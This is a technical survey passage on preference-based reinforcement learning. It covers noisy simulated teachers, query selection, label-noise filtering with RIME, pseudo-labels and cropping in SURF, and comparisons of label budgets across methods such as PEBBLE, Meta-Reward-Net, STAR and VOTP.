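Here r is the true reward, β sets how consistently the teacher prefers the better segment, and γ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The program then reverses the answer with probability ε. The perfect teacher has an infinite β, a γ of 1 and an ε of 0, and each of the other teachers differs from it in one way.

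| Teacher | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious |
| Skipping | Threshold δ for skipping | Gives no label if neither segment's total reward reaches δ |
| Equal | Threshold δ for ties | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than δ |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

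The random teacher with β set to 1 is wrong 27% of the time when the two segments' total rewards differ by 1, and 2% when they differ by 4. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average reward per segment, so the teachers that use them become more demanding as the agent improves.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both learned well from correct labels, including those of the skipping and equal teachers. They often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers, even though the mistaken teacher answers correctly nine times in ten.

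On Quadruped, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This is probably because the perfect teacher picks a winner even when the rewards are almost equal, and training then pushes the two predicted totals apart as if the difference were clear. An "equal" label pulls the totals together, and a skipped query doesn't change them. People should therefore have both options, and the instructions should encourage them to use these options on close pairs.

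Label smoothing, a standard precaution against wrong labels, replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker with 500 labels from the mistaken teacher and found only a marginal gain. Smoothing weakens every label by the same amount, so a wrong label still trains the reward model towards the wrong preference.

Real labels can contradict the true reward much more often than the mistaken teacher's do. Nearly 40% of the labels did so for the students who taught the hopper a backflip. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports rates of 60% and 55% in two sets of human labels for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. Random labels would contradict the true reward about 50% of the time, so these people were probably judging by a different standard from the reward formula, rather than just being careless. If so, a reward model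 that matched their preferences better would still score badly on the benchmark.

### Segment length and the timetable

Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for walking robots and 25-step segments for Meta-World. PEBBLE's original Meta-World segments had 10 steps. Hejna and Sadigh lengthened them to 25 and changed the timing of the sessions, and found that the two changes together improved both PEBBLE and their own method. They showed people every other frame because successive frames hardly differed.

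A longer segment is more likely to contain a whole event, such as reaching a handle and pulling it. But the teacher then has more to remember and may judge mainly by the ending. When Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE with the short-sighted teacher, its average return on Walker was 763, compared with 877 for the perfect teacher, while on Quadruped there was almost no difference. Both comparisons used five runs and the results varied widely, so they are only weak evidence that short-sighted judgments lower the return.

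The benchmark's sessions are too long for most people. On the walking robots, Lee and colleagues divided budgets of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels into ten sessions, so the largest sessions had 200 queries. On Meta-World, they used 200 sessions of 50 or 100 queries. Hejna and Sadigh gave people six to ten queries at a time.

Lee and colleagues also compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. The uniform schedule asks the same number in every session. The decaying schedule makes the number roughly proportional to T/(t + T), where t is the current timestep and T is the episode length, and the increasing schedule makes it proportional to (T + t)/T. The choice made little difference on most tasks, and the test used a perfect teacher that never tired, so it is reasonable to choose whichever schedule is most convenient for the people answering.

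### SENIOR: pairs that differ visibly

Timing queries well doesn't help if the clips are hard to compare. SENIOR, a method by Ni and colleagues, selects pairs in which the robot's hand clearly moves, and in a different direction in each clip.

1. The program draws random pairs of segments from the replay buffer.
2. For each segment, it estimates how densely the hand's positions cluster. With a density estimate f and hand positions p, a pair's motion score is

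$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^0} f_{\sigma^0}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^1} f_{\sigma^1}(p)}$$

3. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest motion scores.
4. It finds the main direction of movement in each segment by principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which the positions vary most. It then shows the teacher the pairs whose directions have the lowest cosine similarity.

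A hand that stays still for 50 steps has a total density up to 50 times that of a hand whose successive positions are far apart, so the motion score easily separates the two. The direction score is less dependable because principal component analysis finds a line but not which way the hand moved along it, so two identical movements can have a similarity of either 1 or −1. Pointing each vector along the actual movement before applying the rule removes this ambiguity.

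SENIOR's exploration bonus compares how dense a hand position is in the preference data, $f_P$, with how dense it is in the agent's experience, $f_E$:

$$r = \hat r(s,a) + \beta_t\, \text{rescale}\left(\frac{f_P(p)}{f_E(p)}\right)$$

The program rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1, and the weight β shrinks exponentially during training. Before rescaling, a position near a door handle with densities of 0.6 and 0.2 has a ratio of 3, while a position near the starting point with densities of 0.3 and 0.9 has a ratio of 0.33. The agent therefore earns more for going back to the handle.

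Ni and colleagues also added SENIOR to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's Q-function fits the labels. With 250 or 1,000 labels per task, the average success rate on six Meta-World tasks rose from 54% to 97%. On Door Lock, SENIOR came close to 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Adding only the selection rule or only the bonus also improved on MRN. The selection rule mattered most on Door Lock, and the bonus mattered most on Handle Press.

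The policies also worked on a physical arm after training in simulation. The SENIOR policy opened a real box in 90% of 20 attempts, compared with at most 55% for the other methods, although Ni and colleagues chose each method's best training run.

A scripted teacher gave all the labels, and no pair is harder for it to label than another. The results therefore show that visible movement is a good sign of an informative pair on these tasks, but not that people answer such pairs faster or more accurately. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, performance with SENIOR's selection rule dropped sharply, so the rule depends on accurate answers as much as other methods do.

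### Telling the teacher what to look at

A person may also answer badly because a clip contains too much to follow. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a way of directing the teacher's attention. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features such as the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop. The program starts from demonstrations, in which people tend to attend to some features and neglect others. An earlier method detects the neglected features from their variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task.

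The program then uses this diagnosis to set its initial belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing queries by mutual information produces questions about them. Before the queries, the teacher sees an on-screen request to focus on the neglected feature, which is identified by name.

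The message also changes how the program interprets the answers. Let Δφ be the difference between clips A and B in each feature, w the feature's weight, and b the attention the teacher pays to it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l b_l\, w_l\, \Delta\phi_l\right)}$$

Suppose clip A is better by 1 unit on distance from the laptop, which has a weight of 1, but worse by 1 unit on tilt, which has a weight of 2. A teacher who considers both features prefers A 27% of the time, while one who considers only distance prefers it 73% of the time. The program therefore sets b to zero for every feature the message leaves out, so the answer changes only the belief about distance.

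In simulation, the corrected belief raised the reward of the chosen behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. Twelve people then tried both ideas, separately and together, with ten queries per task. Each idea improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. Only the message made the queries easier, reducing participants' average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

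The study's task was simpler than it would be in practice, because Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot should do, used a simulated demonstrator, and gave the program the correct list of neglected features. The approach requires someone to list the features in advance, so it doesn't directly suit PEBBLE's neural reward model.

The message is best for the first few queries. In simulations with one neglected feature, its benefit peaked after a few queries and then declined, because answers about that feature alone gave no information about how to balance it against the rest. Some participants also disliked having to ignore the other features.

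### Filtering and reversing wrong labels

Some labels will be wrong however well the program chooses its queries. RIME, from Cheng and colleagues, looks for these errors using each label's cross-entropy loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the teacher's answer. Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label with an unusually high loss is suspect.

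The cut-off comes from the labels the program already trusts. If ρ is the highest loss among them, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A reversed answer then has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ = 0.2, this is 1.71. Because the agent keeps producing new behaviour, even correct labels sometimes have high losses, so RIME adds a margin equal to the standard deviation of the losses times a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the cut-off falls from 3.2 to 2.2, so RIME at first sets aside labels to which the model gave a probability below 4%, and later those below 11%. It reverses any label whose loss exceeds 6.9, meaning a probability below 0.1%. It repeats the check at every training step, so a label it has set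 aside can return.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with label smoothing and adaptive denoising when 30% of the labels were wrong. Adaptive denoising drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the highest losses. The first two columns of results are average returns and the last two are success rates.

| Method | Walker, 1,000 labels | Quadruped, 4,000 labels | Button Press, 20,000 labels | Hammer, 80,000 labels |
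|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Simply dropping suspicious labels accounts for much of the improvement. RIME's more elaborate rule added little on Quadruped and Button Press, and RIME's advantage on Walker comes partly from its warm start.

Wrong labels reduce performance substantially, even with a filter. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's return was 909 when 10% were wrong, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised the return to 741, still less than 500 labels achieved at 20%. On Quadruped and Button Press, too, reducing the error rate from 30% to 20% helped more than doubling the number of labels.

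### Errors that follow a pattern

RIME's main tests used errors spread evenly over all pairs, but people err more on some pairs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pair. With 10% of the labels wrong, RIME's average return was lower than with evenly spread errors in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error pattern. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation across five runs.

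Errors on pairs that the reward model scores as nearly equal were especially damaging on Cheetah, where they lowered RIME's return from 473 to 182 at an error rate of 30%. On Walker, they did less harm than evenly spread errors. RIME's filter has trouble detecting these errors because a prediction of 0.5 gives either answer a loss of only 0.69, well below the cut-off. Choosing queries by entropy makes this worse because it selects the pairs on which RIME cannot detect a mistake.

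Errors on similar clips matter less because confusing them changes the reward only slightly. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The model answered wrongly 46% of the time, mostly on similar images, and the agent reached a return of −201, where 0 would be ideal. When the same share of errors was spread evenly across similar and dissimilar images, the return was −2,237.

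In most tests with patterned errors, at least one method without a filter did better than RIME. SURF, which trains partly on answers from its own reward model, often did worst, probably because those answers repeat the teacher's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues had found the same weakness with evenly spread errors. Averaged over five error rates on Walker, SURF's return was 211 and PEBBLE's was 692.

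Several newer methods handle labelling errors differently. TREND uses three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another. It worked with up to 40% of labels wrong, but it also needed demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe TREND but could not test it because its code is not public. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) learns a representation of the preferred segments as a group and rewards behaviour that resembles it. On recorded data with varying error rates, this method was more stable than existing ones.

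When several people give feedback, a program can also estimate how reliable each of them is. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) do this for simulated trainers who mark single actions as right or wrong. If a trainer is correct with probability C, a "right" mark multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C). This factor is 9 for a trainer who is correct 90% of the time and 1 for a trainer who guesses. It is below 1 for a trainer who is usually wrong, so the program treats that trainer's "right" mark as evidence that the action is bad. The same weighting could apply to comparisons if the trainers want the same behaviour.

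### A pilot before the main run

A short pilot can show whether a teacher can answer the queries that a selection rule produces. The pilot should follow the first feedback session, because disagreement scores mean little before then.

1. Choose 20 pairs uniformly and 20 with the rule being considered.
2. Show all 40 in a random order, then show them again in a new order with the left and right clips swapped. Offer "skip" and "equal" buttons. At nine seconds per query, this takes 12 minutes.
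3. For each set, record the skip rate, the answering time, and how often the teacher chose the same clip both times. Leave out pairs that the teacher skipped or called equal.
4. Convert the agreement into an error rate. If the teacher errs independently with probability ε, the two answers agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 82% implies an error rate of 10%, and agreement of 62% implies about 25%.
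5. Choose the rule whose pairs provide more information after allowing for errors and skips.

Suppose the teacher skips 5% of the uniform pairs and gets 10% of the rest wrong, but skips 30% of the disagreement pairs and gets 25% of the rest wrong. A uniform query then provides at most 0.50 bits (0.95 × 0.53), and a disagreement query at most 0.13 bits (0.70 × 0.19). The disagreement pairs would have to be nearly four times as useful to the reward model to justify choosing them.

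With 20 repeated pairs, the standard error of the agreement is about nine percentage points, so only a large difference in agreement should affect the decision. Repeating pairs also won't expose a teacher who has misunderstood the task and makes the same mistake twice, so it helps to ask teachers to explain a few answers. If agreement is below about 62% even on the uniformly sampled pairs, the clips or the instructions need to change before the main run.

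## Getting more from each label: pseudo-labels and cropped clips in SURF

After 100 labels on Walker, PEBBLE's reward model has trained on 100 pairs of segments, while the replay buffer contains billions of unlabelled pairs. Semi-supervised learning can use these pairs because it trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It works well in image recognition, but it saved few labels when Ibarz and colleagues tried it on Atari.

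Park and colleagues had more success on simulated robots with SURF, which makes two additions to PEBBLE's reward training without taking any more of the teacher's time. SURF uses the reward model's confident predictions as labels for unlabelled pairs of clips, and it crops clips at random while keeping their labels.

### Pseudo-labels above a threshold

At each feedback session, SURF draws extra pairs of segments at random from the replay buffer without showing them to the teacher. It draws 100 for every labelled pair if the budget is under 1,000 labels, and 10 otherwise. The reward model predicts which segment of each extra pair the teacher would prefer, and this prediction becomes the pair's pseudo-label.

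Many of these predictions will be wrong, especially early on, so the program uses a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold τ. The loss is

$$L^{\text{SSL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[L(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\left[L(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,\hat y)\cdot \mathbb{1}(P > \tau)\right]$$

Here L is the usual preference loss, y is the teacher's label, ŷ is the pseudo-label, and P is the probability the model gives to ŷ. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if P exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on the pseudo-labels. Early in training few pairs pass the threshold, so the loss comes mostly from the teacher's labels.

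Park and colleagues set λ to 1. They used a threshold of 0.999 for Cheetah, Window Open and Sweep Into, and 0.99 for the other tasks. For a probability above τ, the predicted rewards of the two segments must differ in total by more than

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The two clips' total predicted rewards must differ by 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99 and by 6.9 for 0.999. These thresholds are high, but the difference at each step can be small. Over 60 steps, a total of 4.6 averages 0.08 per step, less than 4% of the range from −1 to 1 that the reward networks can produce. A slight but consistent bias in the predicted rewards can therefore make the model very confident.

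A single pseudo-label has little effect. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.99, the pseudo-label's gradient on the reward totals is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a teacher's label on a pair where the model gives both answers equal probability. But there are many pseudo-labels, and they all push the model's predictions further from 0.5. Park and colleagues describe this as a form of entropy minimisation, which trains a model to make confident predictions on unlabelled data.

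Pseudo-labels complement disagreement selection, which SURF uses to choose the teacher's queries. If the three reward networks give one segment of a pair probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the program is likely to send the pair to the teacher. If they give 0.995, 0.996 and 0.997, the program labels the pair itself. If all three give 0.9, the pair usually gets neither kind of label, because the networks agree but are not confident enough.

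### Temporal cropping

A teacher who prefers one clip to another would probably still prefer it if both were a little shorter or started slightly later. SURF therefore records segments of 60 steps and trains on random cuts from them. For each pair, it picks one length between 45 and 55 steps and a separate starting point for each segment. The shortened pair keeps the original label.

Both segments must have the same length because the preference predictor compares total rewards. If every step earned a reward of 0.5, a 55-step segment would total 5 points more than a 45-step segment just because it is longer.

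One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different shortened pairs. These overlap so much that they contain far less information than 1,441 labels, but they make it harder for the reward model to memorise a clip. If the model predicted the preference from a single step near the start of a segment, it would be wrong on some of the shortened pairs that omit that step.

Cropping also makes the pseudo-labels more useful. The full procedure at each training step is:

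1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. Crop the labelled pairs.
3. Predict the preferred segment in each unlabelled pair from the full 60 steps.
4. Crop the unlabelled pairs too, keeping the pseudo-labels from step 3.
5. Update the reward model with the loss above, leaving out pseudo-labels below the threshold.

If the total predicted rewards of two unlabelled clips differ by 4.8 over 60 steps, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring clip is preferred is 0.992. Cropping both clips to 50 steps reduces the difference to 4.0, if it is spread evenly, and the probability to 0.982. The model still trains on the cropped pair as if the answer were certain, so the gradient is more than twice as large as without cropping. Consistency regularisation trains a model to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same input. *Shaping Sparse Rewards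 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with thresholded pseudo-labels to predict rewards directly, without comparisons.

The assumption behind cropping fails when a preference depends on a brief event. For example, a robot arm might pull a drawer open in the last five steps of clip A but only hold the handle throughout clip B.

| Part of the clip | True reward, clip A | True reward, clip B |
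|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 55 | 10 | 12 |
| Steps 56 to 60 | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **13** |

The teacher correctly prefers A. But about half of random cuts from A leave out the last five steps completely. If the cut from B covers the same steps, B is the better of the two shortened clips, so the label is wrong. Walking is less vulnerable to this problem because the same movement repeats throughout a clip.

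### Results at equal budgets

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped). A scripted teacher gave both methods the same number of correct labels, and each result is the average of five runs. The budgets ranged from 400 to 10,000 labels on the Meta-World tasks and were either 100 or 1,000 on the locomotion tasks.

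SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks, and on four of them it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The difference was clearest on Window Open with 400 labels, where SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. SURF also did better than PEBBLE on the locomotion tasks.

On Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels greatly improved both the speed of learning and the final return. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination worked best. The results were similar on Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000, so cropping helped even on tasks where one moment can decide the outcome, at least when the labels were correct.

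Park and colleagues also varied the budget on Walker between 50 and 400 labels. SURF did better at every budget, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. They used 100 labels on the same robot to test SURF's settings:

| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in a batch | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Slightly worse at 7 |
| Confidence threshold τ | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | Worse at 0.95, otherwise similar |
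| Weight of pseudo-labels λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | Tuning brought larger gains than for the other two |
| Variation in length from cropping | ±2, ±5, ±10, ±20 steps | Better than no cropping at every value, slightly worse at ±20 than at ±10 |

A threshold of 0.95 is common in image recognition, where a model may have to choose among hundreds of classes. A comparison has only two likely answers, so a model can reach 95% confidence much more easily. Park and colleagues think the drop in performance with seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair comes from overfitting to the unlabelled data.

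Cropping also worked better than two other ways of altering the data. Multiplying the states in a segment by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping. Adding random noise to the states made the results worse. Combining either method with cropping was no better than cropping alone.

For a test with camera images, Park and colleagues replaced soft actor-critic with DrQ-v2, a learner designed for images. SURF again improved on PEBBLE, and on Walker, with only 200 labels, it came close to DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward. But Park and colleagues relied less on pseudo-labels here, using one unlabelled pair per labelled pair instead of four and reducing λ to 0.1 on Walker and Quadruped. On those two tasks they also cropped by only 2 to 6 steps.

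### Training on confident mistakes

A threshold removes doubtful predictions but keeps confident mistakes, which training then reinforces, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose all the labels so far show upright robots moving faster than crouching ones. The reward model may learn to reward height, and give a robot standing still on tiptoe a 99.5% chance of being preferred to one that runs with its body low. This prediction passes the threshold, so the program trains the model to be even more confident about it.

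If a pseudo-label is wrong, a single label from the teacher would far outweigh it, with a gradient of 0.995 against 0.005. But disagreement selection rarely picks a pair on which all three networks make the same mistake, so the teacher is least likely to check the pairs that the program labels itself. This is another reason to include some random queries in every session.

Confirmation bias is hard to see from the training figures alone, because the loss falls and more pairs pass the threshold whether or not the model is right. It shows up as rising confidence while the agent's behaviour stays the same or gets worse. A direct check is to test the model on randomly chosen teacher-labelled pairs that are kept out of training. If the model is more than 99% confident about 50 of these pairs and its confidence is justified, it will get three or more wrong only about 1.4% of the time. With a human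 teacher, some of the apparent errors may be the teacher's own, so those clips are worth watching again.

Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a network can fit a few hundred labels closely, mistakes included, and become very confident. Its pseudo-labels then spread the teacher's errors to similar pairs. A well-calibrated model would not do this. If the teacher gave the wrong answer one time in ten regardless of the pair, the model would never be more than 90% confident in an answer, and no pseudo-label would pass SURF's threshold.

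Cheng and colleagues found that SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks when some labels were wrong. The gap was largest on Walker, where SURF's return was less than a third of PEBBLE's. The other results, shown below, are averages over five error rates with ten runs each.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% |
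| Button Press (success) | 50% | 43% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 16% |

The differences on Button Press and Sweep Into are small compared with the variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need few labels depend too heavily on those labels being right.

SURF has not always shown an advantage over PEBBLE, even with correct labels. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) found that the two methods earned almost the same return on Walker and Cheetah with 100 labels and on Quadruped with 700. Its experiments used SURF's released code and settings, with ten runs per task instead of five. Park's group also used 100 labels on Walker, so a different label budget cannot explain the result there.

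Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *STAR* that SURF scored lower than PEBBLE. They gave each method between 100 and 4,000 correct labels, depending on the task, and divided its score by the score of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. SURF averaged 0.55 on three locomotion tasks and 0.31 on three manipulation tasks, while PEBBLE averaged 0.70 and 0.36. On Cheetah, SURF's critic overestimated the value of the agent's behaviour by 32%, which is consistent with an overconfident reward model.

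All these groups were testing their own methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from SURF. On Button Press and Window Open, Bai's group also used only 100 labels, fewer than Park's group used on any Meta-World task. But three unfavourable comparisons by other groups are enough reason to doubt that pseudo-labels reliably reduce the number of labels needed, particularly with human teachers.

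### Meta-Reward-Net: a second use for the same labels

Liu and colleagues get more from the teacher's labels without adding pseudo-labels. They also use the labels to test the critic. If the critic has learned suitable values, it should give a higher value to the start of the segment that the teacher preferred. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) turns this into a second preference predictor:

$$P_Q[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q(s^0_0, a^0_0)}{\exp Q(s^0_0, a^0_0) + \exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0)}$$

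where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action of each segment. At intervals of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the program uses this predictor to adjust the rewards.

1. It copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on stored experience, using the current reward model.
2. It measures how well the copy's values predict the teacher's labels.
3. It works out how changing the rewards in step 1 would have improved those predictions, and updates the reward model accordingly.
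4. It discards the copy and trains the real critic and the policy on the updated rewards.

Step 3 differentiates through a training step, as MAML does. Suppose the copy gives the first segment a value of 1 and the second a value of 2, but the teacher prefers the first. The copy gives the teacher's answer a probability of only 0.27, so the program changes the rewards in a way that would have brought the two values closer together or reversed their order. The reward model also continues to train on the labels in the usual way.

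The second predictor is only approximate because the Q-function estimates what the current policy would earn after the first action, while the teacher judged what happened in the clip. Two clips that begin with the same state and action get the same value, even if one ends in a fall.

In practice, MRN still did better than both SURF and PEBBLE across six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with 100 to 10,000 correct labels. In a separate test on Walker and Door Open, the performance gap between the three methods narrowed as the budget rose from 100 to 2,000 labels. The critic was also slightly more accurate with MRN. On Door Open, its mean squared error was 0.48 with MRN, 0.52 with PEBBLE and 0.60 with SURF.

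Using each label twice also gives wrong labels more influence. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, MRN did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. On Hammer, its success rate was 6%, lower than SURF's.

### Limiting the model's confidence

STAR, the method that Bai and colleagues proposed, does the opposite of what SURF does with confident predictions. It uses label smoothing, so that a label of 1 becomes 1 − ε. Training on ordinary labels always rewards a larger gap between the two segments' totals, however large the gap already is. With smoothed labels, the best gap is finite:

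$$\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.01, this gap is 4.6, which is also the gap that gives a preference probability of 0.99, SURF's threshold. SURF pushes the totals of unlabelled pairs further apart when they already differ by more than 4.6, while STAR pulls the totals of labelled pairs back towards that gap.

STAR also trains a second, more cautious critic that uses only actions in the replay buffer, and keeps the policy close to the actions this critic rates highly. This prevents the agent from pursuing high value estimates that its experience doesn't support. On the six tasks where SURF averaged 0.43 and PEBBLE 0.53, MRN averaged 0.70 and STAR 0.94. Part of STAR's lead could come from its use of a different reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, so the results of removing parts of STAR are more informative than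 this comparison.

| Version of STAR | Cheetah (return) | Window Open (success) | Sweep Into (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Without label smoothing | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Without the cautious critic | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Without either | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Label smoothing brought only a marginal gain when Lee and colleagues used it to counter wrong labels. Here the labels were correct but scarce, and smoothing helped by preventing overconfidence. Tasks with few labels did best with stronger smoothing (a larger ε), as expected if overfitting is the main problem.

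Other methods keep pseudo-labels but use them more cautiously. *LEASE* (2024), which learns from recorded data, accepts a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and its uncertainty is low. This should remove more errors than SURF's single threshold, but not all of them. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses data labelled with numerical rewards rather than preferences. It gives unlabelled steps an estimated lower bound on their reward instead of the most likely value, which discourages the agent from seeking out behaviour the labels don't cover. In a simulation repeated 20 times, this clearly outperformed ordinary pseudo-labels, especially when the labelled data had little variety.

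### Pseudo-labels from outside the reward model

Confirmation bias arises because the model that supplies the pseudo-labels also learns from them. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking pseudo-labels from a video model trained on recordings of everyday human activities. Its method, VOTP, learns from existing recordings of robots and needs only about ten labels.

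The video model turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar lists. The program then matches the labelled clips to the unlabelled ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a fixed amount of mass from one set of points to another. Here, moving mass between similar clips is cheap. If μ(a, u) is the mass moved from labelled clip a to unlabelled clip u, and the teacher preferred a to b, this label supports preferring u to v by

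$$\mu(a,u)\,\mu(b,v) - \mu(a,v)\,\mu(b,u)$$

Suppose a and b are the only labelled clips. The program moves 0.4 from a to u and from b to v, and 0.1 from a to v and from b to u. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. Dividing by the largest possible value, 0.25, gives a normalised score of 0.6 in favour of u. With more labels, the program adds their contributions. It discards pairs whose scores are closer to zero than a set cut-off. Raising the cut-off generally improved the results, but on one task a very high cut-off left too few pairs.

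Luu and colleagues compared VOTP with an offline version of SURF and with LiRE, which ranks clips in a list so that each label gives information about several pairs. Every method had ten labels, and each result averages five runs. The last column shows the reward model's results with teacher labels instead of pseudo-labels for all the unlabelled pairs. Locomotion results are normalised scores, and Meta-World results are success rates in percent.

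| Data | Ten labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | All pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed-quality recordings | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Walker, mixed-quality recordings | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Average of four locomotion datasets | 65.3 | 59.5 | 83.2 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Average of four Meta-World tasks | 31.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 80.1 |

SURF's pseudo-labels helped considerably on Walker and Meta-World but did serious harm on Hopper. Luu and colleagues attribute the harm to confirmation bias. The Hopper recordings in the first row were also the only ones with human labels. SURF received only the ten labels, so it had no later feedback session to correct its mistakes.

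VOTP's pseudo-labels were as useful as real labels on locomotion, but not on Meta-World, where LiRE came close to VOTP without any pseudo-labels. With VOTP, a physical arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts after 5 human labels and opened a drawer in 7 of 10 after 10 labels. With a reward model trained on the human labels alone, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. That model also gave high rewards to parts of a failed attempt, which VOTP's did not.

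A video model has its own biases and may miss differences that matter to a particular teacher. It can only help with preferences that depend on what a clip shows, so it would not detect how much force a robot uses if the force has no visible effect.

For text, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses the reward model to produce pseudo-labels but checks its scores against real labels. For each user, it fits a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities, using only that user's comparisons. It labels a response only when this probability is clearly high or low. It also resets the reward model to random weights before each round but keeps the old model's pseudo-labels. On real conversations with chatbots, with 25 labelled comparisons per user, the method predicted 83.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 81.3% for the best method without pseudo-labels. The difference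 is smaller than the standard deviation over five runs.

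## Comparing how many labels the methods need

Park and colleagues report that PEBBLE needs about six times as many labels as SURF on Window Open, and Hejna and Sadigh report that few-shot learning reduces the number of labels needed 20-fold on Meta-World. These figures are hard to compare because the experiments differ in tasks, clip lengths, selection rules and the data available beforehand.

### The published results side by side

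In the table, "level" means the agent did about as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A scripted teacher gave all the labels.

| Method | Task | Label budget | Steps per segment | Selection rule | Data from earlier tasks | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 1,400 | 50 | Entropy | None | 10 | Level |
| PEBBLE | Window Open | 2,500 | 10 | Entropy | None | 10 | Level |
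| PEBBLE | Drawer Open, Sweep Into | 25,000 or 50,000 | 10 | Entropy | None | 10 | Level |
| SURF | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 100 or 1,000 | 60, cropped to 45–55 | Disagreement | None | 5 | Better than PEBBLE |
| SURF | Window Open | 400 | 60, cropped to 45–55 | Disagreement | None | 5 | Level, near 100% success |
| SURF | Hammer | 10,000 | 60, cropped to 45–55 | Disagreement | None | 5 | Better than PEBBLE |
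| Few-shot | Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 25 | Disagreement | 1.5 million labels | 5 | Level |
| Few-shot | Button Press | 500 | 25 | Disagreement | 1.5 million labels | 5 | Below level |
| Few-shot | Drawer Open | 1,000 | 25 | Disagreement | 1.5 million labels | 5 | Level |
| Few-shot | Sweep Into | 2,500 | 25 | Disagreement | 1.5 million labels | 5 | Level |

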